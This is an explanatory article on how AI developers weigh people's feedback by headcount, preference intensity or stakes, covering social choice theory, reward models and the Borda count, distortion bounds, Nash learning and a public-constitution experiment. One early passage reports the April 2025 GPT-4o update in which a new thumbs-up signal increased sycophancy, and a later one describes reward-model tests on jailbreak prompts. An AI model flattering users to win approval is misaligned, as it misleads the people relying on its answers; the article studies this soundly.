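# Weighting feedback by headcount, preference intensity or stakes in revising AI behavior

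## Three ways to weigh people's feedback on an AI system

Companies keep changing how their AI systems behave long after release, and they base many of the changes on feedback from people. Users give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, paid raters pick the better of two answers, members of the public sit on panels that discuss rules of conduct, and customers write in to complain. These people often disagree, so a developer has to decide how much weight to give each person. It can weight everyone equally, give more weight to those who care more, or give more weight to those who have more to gain or lose.

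The mathematics for this choice comes from social choice theory, the study of how a group turns conflicting preferences into one decision. The field took its modern form in the 1950s, but researchers have applied it to AI training only in the last few years.

### Where feedback enters a revision

Most feedback reaches a language model through a reward signal, any score that makes some answers more likely and others less likely during training. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new answers to guide the chatbot's training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats the raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When raters hold different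 values, fitting one score to all of them settles their disagreement by a rule built into the statistical model. This is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another to the gap between the two answers' scores.

Developers also combine several reward signals, and adding one can shift influence between groups of people. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's finding, made only after the update, that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

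Before a launch, developers run an A/B test, in which some users try the new version and their results are compared with those of the existing version. In its account of the same update, OpenAI reported that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI staff also chat with each new model to form an impression of it, which they call a "vibe check" (Willison, 2025). At this step, only the sampled users and the staff who took part are counted. Everyone else has a weight of zero, including people who never use the product but are affected by it.

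Developers can also use written rules. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, and a model applies them to produce the preference data that raters would otherwise supply. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that somebody still has to decide who has a say in the list. The researchers who introduced the method described their list as fairly ad hoc. Feedback can also decide whether a model stays available. OpenAI (2026) said it had withdrawn GPT-4o and then restored it after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", both paid tiers. It later set a final retirement date of February 13, 2026.

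Each of these steps weights people, even if nobody chose the weights. A developer that simply adds up ratings gives a user who rates a hundred answers a hundred times the influence of a user who rates one. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find stakeholders with preferences at every stage of development, from the decision to build a system, through the choice of data and labels, to its behavior in use. (A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a system or is affected by it, whether or not they use it.) According to them, developers usually combine those preferences implicitly or not at all, and the right weights may differ from one stage to the next.

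### The weighted sum

One formula covers all three policies. Number the people from 1 to n. Let uᵢ(x) stand for the benefit that person i gets from option x, and let wᵢ stand for the weight that the developer gives that person. The developer then picks the option with the largest total:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

If every weight is 1 and every u is a true measure of benefit, this total is utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's benefit from the option. Developers cannot directly observe true benefits, so each of the three rules uses a different substitute for them.

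Headcount weighting counts every person's feedback equally, however much they care or stand to lose. Every weight w is 1, and each person's benefit u, whatever its size, becomes 1 if they favor the option, 0 if they do not mind, and −1 if they object.

Intensity weighting counts feedback in proportion to how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another. The weights can stay at 1 because u now includes the strength of preference that the person reports.

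Under stakes weighting, feedback counts in proportion to how much the decision affects the person's life, whether or not they say so. Here the person supplies only the direction, and the size goes into w, from evidence about their situation. A precise version comes from a philosopher and an economist, Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They define a stake as the difference that a decision makes to a person's interests, in a broad sense that takes in more than money or states of mind, and they add that it "does not suffice to feel strongly about an issue" to earn more power. They then prove a short theorem. Take two options, give each voter a weight equal to the gap between what the two options do for that voter's interests, and let everyone vote for the option that serves them better. The votes for the first option add up to everything its supporters would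 gain from it, and the votes against add up to everything its opponents would lose. If the first pile is larger, so is the sum of interests under that option. (Their general version also allows extra weight for people who are badly off.)

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that the theorem does not make voting pointless, because knowing people's stakes does not settle the answer. An outsider can often tell roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which outcome that person would want.

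Social choice theorists call a voting rule anonymous if the result stays the same when two voters swap ballots. Headcount weighting passes this test, and so does a plain sum of reported intensities, because the intensity is written on the ballot. Stakes weighting fails because the weight belongs to the person. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI developers should require anonymity as elections do. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity means much on its own, since a system that ignores everyone also treats everyone alike.

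### One hundred users, three revisions

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and its developer can make one of three revisions. Revision A, perhaps a livelier tone, gives 70 people a benefit of 1 unit each. Revision B restores something that 25 enthusiasts miss. They report a benefit of 4 units each, but the actual benefit is 2. Revision C corrects a behavior that seriously harms 5 people. It spares each of them a loss of 30 units, which they report as 2. The groups don't overlap, and each revision affects only its own group.

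| Revision | People who benefit | Reported benefit each | Change in each life | Headcount total | Reported-intensity total | Stakes total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 25 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 150 |

Three developers with the same users and the same facts make different revisions. The one who counts how many users favor each revision makes A, the one who adds up the reported strength of their preferences makes B, and the one who weights feedback by stakes makes C.

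B and C can give different results because caring about a change is different from having one's life altered by it. The 25 enthusiasts may feel as strongly as they report about something that matters only moderately to how their lives go, or they may have exaggerated to make sure someone listened. The 5 may not have traced the damage to the chatbot, or may have got used to it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey single out getting used to harm as a particularly difficult problem, with the example of women who support decisions that keep them in a subordinate position. A reported number can therefore mismeasure a stake because the report doesn't match the feeling or because the feeling doesn't match the effect. Ordinary language uses the same words for strong feelings and high stakes. *Voting Squared*, a law-review article on voting reform, faults one-person-one-vote for neglecting people whose interests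 in an outcome are "stronger" than other people's, a word that fits the 25 and the 5 equally well.

The table also shows two mistakes that are easy to make when weighting by stakes. The first is counting the size of a benefit twice. A developer who gave each of the 5 a weight of 30 and then multiplied it by a benefit of 30 would credit revision C with 4,500 units, thirty times the true figure. The second is using weights from one choice in another. Stakes depend on the options being compared, which is why Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure them separately for every pair. The 5 have a great deal at stake when C is an option, but nothing at stake between A and B. If they kept their weight of 30 in a vote between A and B, they would have 150 votes against 120 for everyone else.

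The formula assumes that people's benefits should be added together, which is itself a choice. Halpern and colleagues describe one answer that gives everybody 2 units of benefit and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, so the averages are equal. A developer who multiplied the benefits instead of adding them would prefer the first answer (for two people, 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3), because multiplying gives a much lower total when somebody is left with little.

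### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

The questions a developer asks raters determine which of these totals it can compute. A rater gives ordinal feedback by picking the better answer, and cardinal feedback by also reporting how much better it is, for example that the left-hand answer is worth 4 units more.

Ordinal feedback is enough for a headcount. Asked to choose between A and B, 70 of the 100 users would pick A, 25 would pick B and 5 would have no preference, and those figures would be the same if the 25 stood to gain 200 units each. Halpern and colleagues give a starker case, in which raters split evenly between two answers. The raters may all be indifferent and picking at random, or they may be two camps with strong, opposing preferences. A developer who has only one comparison from each person cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

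Many rating scales show the order of people's judgments but don't reliably measure the differences between them. A harm score of 4 means more harm than a score of 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. A developer who averages the scores assumes that the steps are equal.

### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Headcount weighting needs no unit of benefit, since it fixes every gain at 1. Both other rules need one that means the same thing for different people, and none exists. If the 25 enthusiasts had happened to write 2 where they wrote 4, with exactly the same feelings, revision B would have scored 50 and lost to A. (The switch comes at 2.8.)

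The common remedy is to rescale everyone's answers to a standard size. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on different features of an outcome, scales each list to a geometric length of 1, and takes the plain average. The paper acknowledges that the method "requires fixing a common normalization" and that one could instead make each person's weights add up to 1. The choice can change the result even when people's preferences stay the same. If one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features and another cares about both equally, the average puts about 2.4 times as much weight on the first feature as on the second with geometric scaling, and 3 times as much when each person's weights add up to 1.

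Rescaling can also erase the differences that a developer set out to measure. If the developer in the 100-user example sets each person's strongest reported preference to 1, revision A scores 70, B scores 25 and C scores 5, the same as in a headcount.

People also use the same scale in different ways. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared two ways of collecting aesthetic judgments, ratings from 1 to 5 and choices between pairs. Annotators' average ratings ran from 2.30 to 3.65, and one annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases while another did so in 81%. Annotators who chose between pairs agreed more closely with the group's ranking, though they differed in how often they declared a tie, from never to a quarter of cases.

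Differences between groups' scores may not be only habits that a developer can measure and subtract. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examines how people from different demographic groups scored AI-generated images for harm from 0 to 4, and tests whether higher scores from a group went with more severe harm. When trained experts following written guidelines judged the severity, the link was weakest for Latinx and East Asian raters, although these groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others. When the researchers used the collective judgment of the other raters instead, Black raters were the least in line, which they had not been in the comparison with experts. A developer who wants to correct a group's scores therefore has to choose a standard first, and that choice partly determines whose scores look wrong. An unusual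 score may reflect an unusual way of using the scale or a different and accurate perception of harm.

Some people will misreport their views on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators who score a response out of 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average should be 5. By writing 0 instead, the third evaluator pulls the average down to 4, closer to the result they want. The median, or middle score, stays at 6 whatever the third evaluator writes. Exaggeration doesn't change it because it doesn't depend on how far below the middle a score lies, but that also means it leaves out part of what intensity weighting was supposed to capture.

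Stakes weighting avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on people's own scores, but someone still has to come up with the figure of 30. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this requires a wider theory of justice that defines what counts as a person's interest. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on how groups authorize decisions, lists further obstacles: stakes can have several dimensions that are hard to compare, they can be uncertain, the decision itself can change them, and people can misstate them for advantage. It concludes that stakes are inputs that a decision-maker declares, and suggests that where no common unit fits, reporting separate classes of people may be more honest than forcing everything into one figure. A rough figure can still be enough when the gap is wide. In the 100-user example, revision C stays ahead of A as long as each of the 5 would lose more than 14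 units, so the choice would be the same even if the true loss were half the estimated 30.

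## How standard preference training counts people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual training procedure, which uses comparisons and a reward model. It gives each person a weight somewhere between what headcount and intensity weighting would give.

### From comparisons to one set of scores

The reward model is a function r that gives each answer a score, and the developer fits it to everyone's pooled choices. (If raters rank several answers at once, developers often break the ranking up into pairs.) The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

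P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. To find the scores, the developer minimizes a loss, which adds up a penalty for every comparison in the data:

Loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. With only two answers, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted win rate matches the observed one, so an answer that wins 73% of its comparisons ends up scoring 1 point higher than the other.

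The formula describes one person who is sometimes inconsistent, but developers fit it to comparisons from many people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the preferences of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's comparisons. If X beats Y in 73% of comparisons, the scores are the same whether every rater mildly prefers X or 73% of raters would always pick X and 27% would always pick Y.

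Next, the developer trains the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. In the ideal case, this multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × score), where a larger k means a weaker penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Halpern and colleagues warn that this step can magnify small errors in the scores. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.05 points, a k of 100 makes the higher-scoring answer about 150 times as likely as the other.

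The starting model also matters, because an answer it almost never gives can stay rare even if raters like it. Direct preference optimization fits the chatbot to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, states that the choice of starting model in this method determines whose preferences count more.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

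An answer's Borda score is how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, averaged over the population. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers in the order of their Borda scores. The identity behind this theorem goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results in the 1920s. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated it for chatbot training with raters who want different things.

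Training adjusts each answer's score until the loss stops falling. At that point, the win rate predicted for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. All the answers have the same pool of opponents, so the predicted average depends only on an answer's own score and rises with it. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

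*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count. Developers may be using a voting rule without knowing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that training objectives can act as a Borda count even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

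An example with three answers shows what the rule rewards. Of 100 raters, 60 rank X first, Y second and Z last, and the other 40 rank Y first, Z second and X last. The raters make no mistakes, and they compare each pair of answers equally often.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average win rate | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
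| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks Y first, although most raters prefer X. Y does well because nobody ranks it last. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the Borda count favors breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Critics of the method reply that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

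Many developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule. A model fitted to majority labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), so X comes first. The labels also omit the size of each majority, since a pair that splits 51 to 49 gets the same label as one that splits 99 to 1.

The Borda count can conflict with both the majority's preference and total benefit. Suppose each of the 60 gets 10 units of benefit from X, 1 from Y and 0 from Z, while each of the 40 gets 0, 2 and 1. The total benefit is then 600 units for X, 140 for Y and 40 for Z. In every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher total, but the reward model puts Y first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

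The cause is Z, an answer that nobody would choose. If the developer removes it from the comparisons, X beats Y by 60 to 40. People's influence therefore depends partly on which answers are in the pool. Language models make this worse by producing many paraphrases of the same answer, each of which counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone must define how similar two answers are.

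The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 supporters of X pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate falls from 70% to 40%, Z's rises to 50%, and X wins with 60%.

### How strong preferences count, and where they stop

Since this feedback is ordinal, the strength of a preference affects the result only because people with a strong preference choose more consistently. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own benefits in place of r, someone who prefers X by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 10 units picks it almost every time.

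A rater's influence is the amount by which they pick their favorite more often than half the time. This is 2.5 percentage points for a gap of 0.1, 23 points for a gap of 1, and just under 50 points for a gap of 10. Raising the gap from 0.1 to 1 multiplies influence by about nine, so for weak preferences the procedure comes close to intensity weighting. Raising it from 1 to 10 multiplies influence by only 2.2. Larger gaps add almost nothing, because nobody can pick their favorite more than 100% of the time.

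Suppose 70% of raters prefer X by 1 unit and 30% prefer Y by 10. X's supporters choose it in 73% of their comparisons and Y's supporters almost never do, so X wins 51% overall. The reward model therefore scores X 0.05 points above Y, even though raters prefer Y by 2.3 units on average. X would still win if Y's supporters cared a thousand times as much, because they already choose Y almost every time.

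If the split is 60% to 40%, X wins only 44% of comparisons, so Y wins. A minority that cares ten times as much as the majority needs about 32% of the raters to win. A pure headcount would require more than 50%, and true intensity weighting just over 9%.

The 100 users in the previous section's example can compare revisions A and C in the same way, if a unit of benefit there equals a unit of gap here. The 70 who each gain 1 unit from A pick it 73% of the time, the 5 whom C would each spare a loss of 30 always pick C, and the remaining 25 split evenly. A wins by about 64 to 36, although C would do more than twice as much good.

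If raters never err, even this limited effect of intensity disappears. A person who slightly prefers X then picks it as reliably as a person whose life depends on it, so X wins 70% of comparisons in the first example. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each person's contribution to an answer's Borda score is then the share of alternatives that the person ranks below it. The score therefore uses everyone's full ranking but not how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

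Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

Consistency is also a poor measure of intensity. A rater may pick the answer without a typo every time, even though the typo hardly matters to them. The same rater may pick almost at random between two medical answers because they can't tell which one is dangerous. Raters can also fake consistency, since someone with a mild preference can pick the same side every time and count as much as anyone can.

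However, the ceiling on each person's influence prevents a few people with the most extreme preferences from deciding the outcome, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to such people could be quite dangerous. They also find that the procedure does rank answers by average benefit if each person's departures from the average look like random noise that is similar for every answer, so that no answer is especially divisive. This may be roughly true of small differences in style, but it isn't true in the Pell Grant case, where the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of content.

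The same researchers tested the theory on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of it, raters had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52.4% of cases, and one trained on the harmlessness half did so in 3.7%. A model trained on both halves did so in 25.1%, like a compromise between two groups of voters.

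Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They judged answers by the bottom of the range, which in effect gives extra weight to whoever likes an answer least. Under this rule, the best of these models scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%). The test covered only the scores, not a chatbot trained on them, and its two "groups" were sets of instructions rather than people with different values.

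### What a second comparison adds

The 51% result in the 70–30 example could also have come from a different population. If every person preferred X by 0.05 units, X would still win 51% of comparisons. Switching from X to Y would then make people slightly worse off on average, whereas in the original population it would make them 2.3 units better off. When each person supplies a single comparison, the two populations produce the same data, so no training method can distinguish them, however many people take part. Halpern and colleagues show that this problem arises whenever the chance of picking an answer doesn't rise linearly with the gap in benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who never err, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

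Collecting a second comparison from each person can distinguish the two populations described in the previous section, one indifferent and one split between committed camps. Suppose each person chooses between a formal and a chatty answer to each of two questions. If everyone is indifferent, a person's two choices match by chance half the time. If half the people always want formal answers and half always want chatty ones, the two choices always match. Each question splits 50–50 in both cases, so the developer has to record which choices came from the same person to tell the populations apart.

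Two papers develop this idea. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and argues for feedback on three answers at a time, which gives several linked judgments from each person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that raters never err. In both models, a developer with one comparison per person cannot tell which of two answers is better by a standard that gives weight to equality, such as the product of everyone's benefits. With two comparisons per person, and under mild conditions, the developer can work out the whole distribution of preferences in the population and then apply any standard.

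Ge and colleagues also find that one comparison per person is enough to maximize average benefit. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because they assume away the differences in overall intensity that made the 70–30 example difficult. They represent each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of an answer, and every list has the same geometric length, much as in the heart-transplant method described earlier. One person can care more about tone and another more about accuracy, but nobody can care ten times as much as somebody else about everything. Two comparisons can reveal what kinds of preferences people have, but under this assumption they can't show that one group cares more overall.

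If each person made many independent comparisons, a developer could fit separate scores for every rater and recover the intensity of their preferences, at least as far as the consistency of their choices reflects it. Gölz and colleagues note that this would eliminate the loss. But few raters answer that many questions, and someone who sees the same pair twice may just repeat their first answer.

Developers can also change what they ask raters. When raters have to choose, a true tie is recorded as a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people and when it reflects ties hidden by the forced choice. Halpern and colleagues also list asking for the best of three answers and recording how long each rater takes to decide, since response times can indicate how strong a preference is. A more direct approach is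 to ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, which a later section covers.

### How much benefit can be lost

A developer without full information might still choose well most of the time. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any choice could have achieved to the average benefit a given method delivers. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means people could end up with a fifth of the average benefit that was possible.

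Gölz and colleagues calculate it for raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They score each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then multiply the difference between two answers' scores by a number that measures how reliably people choose, which Halpern and colleagues write as η (eta). A person picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one 73% of the time when η is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 4.6.

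When each person provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 once η is large. For standard training, the worst case lies between order η and order η², as long as there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The upper limit is the square of D.

| η | Best possible answer chosen over worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
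|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable raters (higher η) make the guarantee worse because preference intensity has a ceiling. At a low η, even people with the strongest preferences sometimes choose the option they like less, so choices still reflect how much people care. At a high η, people with moderate preferences choose almost as consistently as those with the strongest ones.

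The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose η is 10 and 4.8% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from every answer except the special one. The minority always picks the special answer and the majority leans slightly against it, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer therefore can't be identified from the data, even though it provides about five times as much average benefit as any other.

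If each person provides two or more comparisons, a method might find the special answer by looking for correlations in people's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that standard training still can't guarantee a lower distortion, and neither can any other method that rarely picks an answer that loses every head-to-head contest. Most people would want a voting rule to have that property. But a slight change to the example makes the special answer lose all its contests, so these methods rarely pick it.

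### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. The developer trains a model to predict how often people would prefer one answer to another, rather than to give each answer a score. Two versions of the chatbot then compete to produce the answer that more people prefer. The goal is an equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival would beat more than half the time on average.

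If one answer beats every other in a head-to-head vote, Nash learning always gives that answer. In the three-answer example it picks X, whereas standard training picked Y. Sometimes no answer beats all the others. A third of people might rank X over Y over Z, another third Y over Z over X, and the rest Z over X over Y, so each answer loses to one of the others by two to one. Nash learning then gives each answer a third of the time.

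Nash learning still caps how much intensity counts. In the 70–30 example it also picks X, which wins 51% of comparisons. On the scale from 0 to 1, η is 10 in this example, and X provides less than a quarter of the average benefit that Y would. This is close to the method's worst case, a factor of 5. Its guarantee is the best available for this kind of data, but it can still leave a minority with strong preferences far worse off than intensity weighting would.

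Nash learning has a larger advantage when the developer keeps the chatbot close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with η, while the limit for Nash learning stays the same. Suppose η is 10 and there are three answers, K, L and M. Two people in 10,000 get a benefit of 1 from L and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from M, 0.1 from K and nothing from L. Against M, L wins about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000 and K wins 2.2. If M appears in the data more than 20,000 times as often as K or L, these comparisons determine the scores, and L scores higher than K. If the starting model almost never gives M, the penalty for moving away from that model prevents training from making M common, and the chatbot learns to give L. The average benefit is then 0.0002, compared with 0.1 if it gave K.

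Here a tiny minority's preference overrides that of nearly everyone else, which is the opposite of the 70–30 result. Both results come from the flat end of the Bradley-Terry curve. The majority prefers K to L, but it likes M so much more than either that its preference between K and L barely affects the results of comparisons with M. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the direct comparison between K and L, which K wins 73% of the time.

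### What the bounds leave open

A worst-case bound does not measure any deployed model. The examples behind it need populations that balance exactly or data in which one answer appears thousands of times as often as another, and nobody has shown that real users or datasets look like that. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can get when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches a more favorable conclusion about the standard method, which its subtitle describes as "a decent utilitarian aligner". In this follow-up, which shares an author with the original paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study the mismatch between the training data and the starting model's own answers, and add a limit on extreme scores.

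The value of η is also uncertain. Gölz and colleagues chose 99% reliability to illustrate the bound and did not estimate it from rater data. η depends on the person with the most at stake, because the largest possible benefit sets the top of the scale. If a gap of 1 unit in the 100-user example means a 73% chance that a user picks the better option, a loss of 30 units implies an η of 30, and the best guarantee becomes a distortion of 15.

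Real training can also do worse than the bounds suggest. In the theory, the developer can set each answer's score independently, but a real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers it. The theory also treats raters as a random sample of the people whose benefit is at issue, but paid raters may not be such a sample.

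The benefit in these calculations is whatever drives people's choices between answers. The average leaves out harm that people haven't noticed or that falls on people who never rate an answer, so even a method with a distortion of 1 could fail to account for it.

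## Equal votes in public panels on model rules

Standard training gives people unequal influence as a by-product of the mathematics. Some developers and researchers have instead tried to give each person the same say from the start. They recruit a panel to represent a wider public, ask its members how a model should behave, and count every member equally.

### The argument for equal votes

The best-known formal argument is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. It covers a choice between two options, such as adopting a rule or leaving it out. Each voter supports one option, supports the other or is indifferent. May proved that majority rule is the only method that meets all of these conditions:

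- The method gives a result, which can be a tie, for every possible set of votes.
- The result stays the same when voters swap ballots (anonymity).
- If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves toward it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

To prove this, suppose 100 people vote and nobody is indifferent. Anonymity means only the totals matter. A 50–50 split must be a tie, because if everyone switched sides, the result would have to reverse even though the totals stayed the same. Changing one vote then makes one option win 51 to 49, and further votes keep it ahead.

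Anonymity is the condition that rules out extra weight for the people a decision affects most. In the 100-user example, votes in proportion to stakes give 30 votes to each of the 5 users whom revision C protects and one to each of revision A's 70 supporters, so C wins by 150 to 70. If 2 of those 5 users swapped ballots with 2 of A's supporters, A would win by 128 to 92.

The theorem is a weaker argument against intensity weighting because its voters cannot report how strongly they feel, so it compares only methods that ignore intensity. It also does not specify who gets a vote, so a developer who polled only the people a chatbot had harmed could satisfy every condition.

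Political philosophers also defend equal votes as a way of respecting people who disagree. Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), argues that majority voting gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. Unequal votes require someone to decide whose interests or opinions matter more to the question, and people who disagree about the question will often disagree about that too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead distribute power in proportion to stakes.

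Equal votes also limit what people can gain by exaggerating. An enthusiast who reports twice their true benefit still has only one vote. With two options, nobody can do better than vote honestly, because a vote for the option they like less can only help that option. This protection weakens with three or more options, where voters can gain by misreporting their rankings, as in the Borda example. It also depends on the developer being able to stop people from voting twice.

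### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked members of the public to write the principles for constitutional AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, the resulting language model was the first trained on principles from a public process. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they wanted a procedure that people could accept as fair even if they disliked some of the results.

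A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Its tools could not track race, so the researchers could not match the sample on race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Anyone who had never heard of the technology therefore had no vote, even if it affected them.

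The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 votes each (the paper reports 34).

Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and anything they considered irrelevant, which took some judgment. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because new principles alone would not enable the model to report anything.

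The researchers then ranked the remaining statements by how widely different groups of participants agreed with them, and worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own list. They merged statements that made the same point, since repeating an idea would have given it extra influence in training. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

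About half the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides of an issue, and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described good behavior more often than it prohibited bad behavior.

The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias than the other in all nine categories. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public list's emphasis on accessibility.

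Human raters found the models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly favored the model with Anthropic's list, by 22 Elo points, which means it was preferred in about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant.

Some answers differed in ways that matched the lists. When a user asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model declined to give an opinion on political survey questions more often, which probably explains why its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the political spectrum.

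Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its list. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules. For example, the public's list includes rules in favor of clear, concise answers and answers that reflect all sides of a situation. On a complicated subject, the model has to favor one of these, and the participants did not vote on which.

### Agreement across opinion groups

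Statements were selected by their group-aware consensus, a score based on agreement within each group rather than a simple headcount. To calculate it, Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides them into clusters. Here it found two, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants reported elsewhere in the paper.) Polis then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares.

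Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100, and the researchers have room for only one of two statements.

| Statement | Agreement in the group of 900 | Agreement in the group of 100 | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The first statement ranks higher by headcount, but the second ranks higher by product because one low figure pulls down the whole product, as it did with people's benefits in the first section. The last statement included in the 2023 experiment scored 0.723. With two groups, that score requires at least 72.3% agreement in each, or 85% in each if the groups agree equally.

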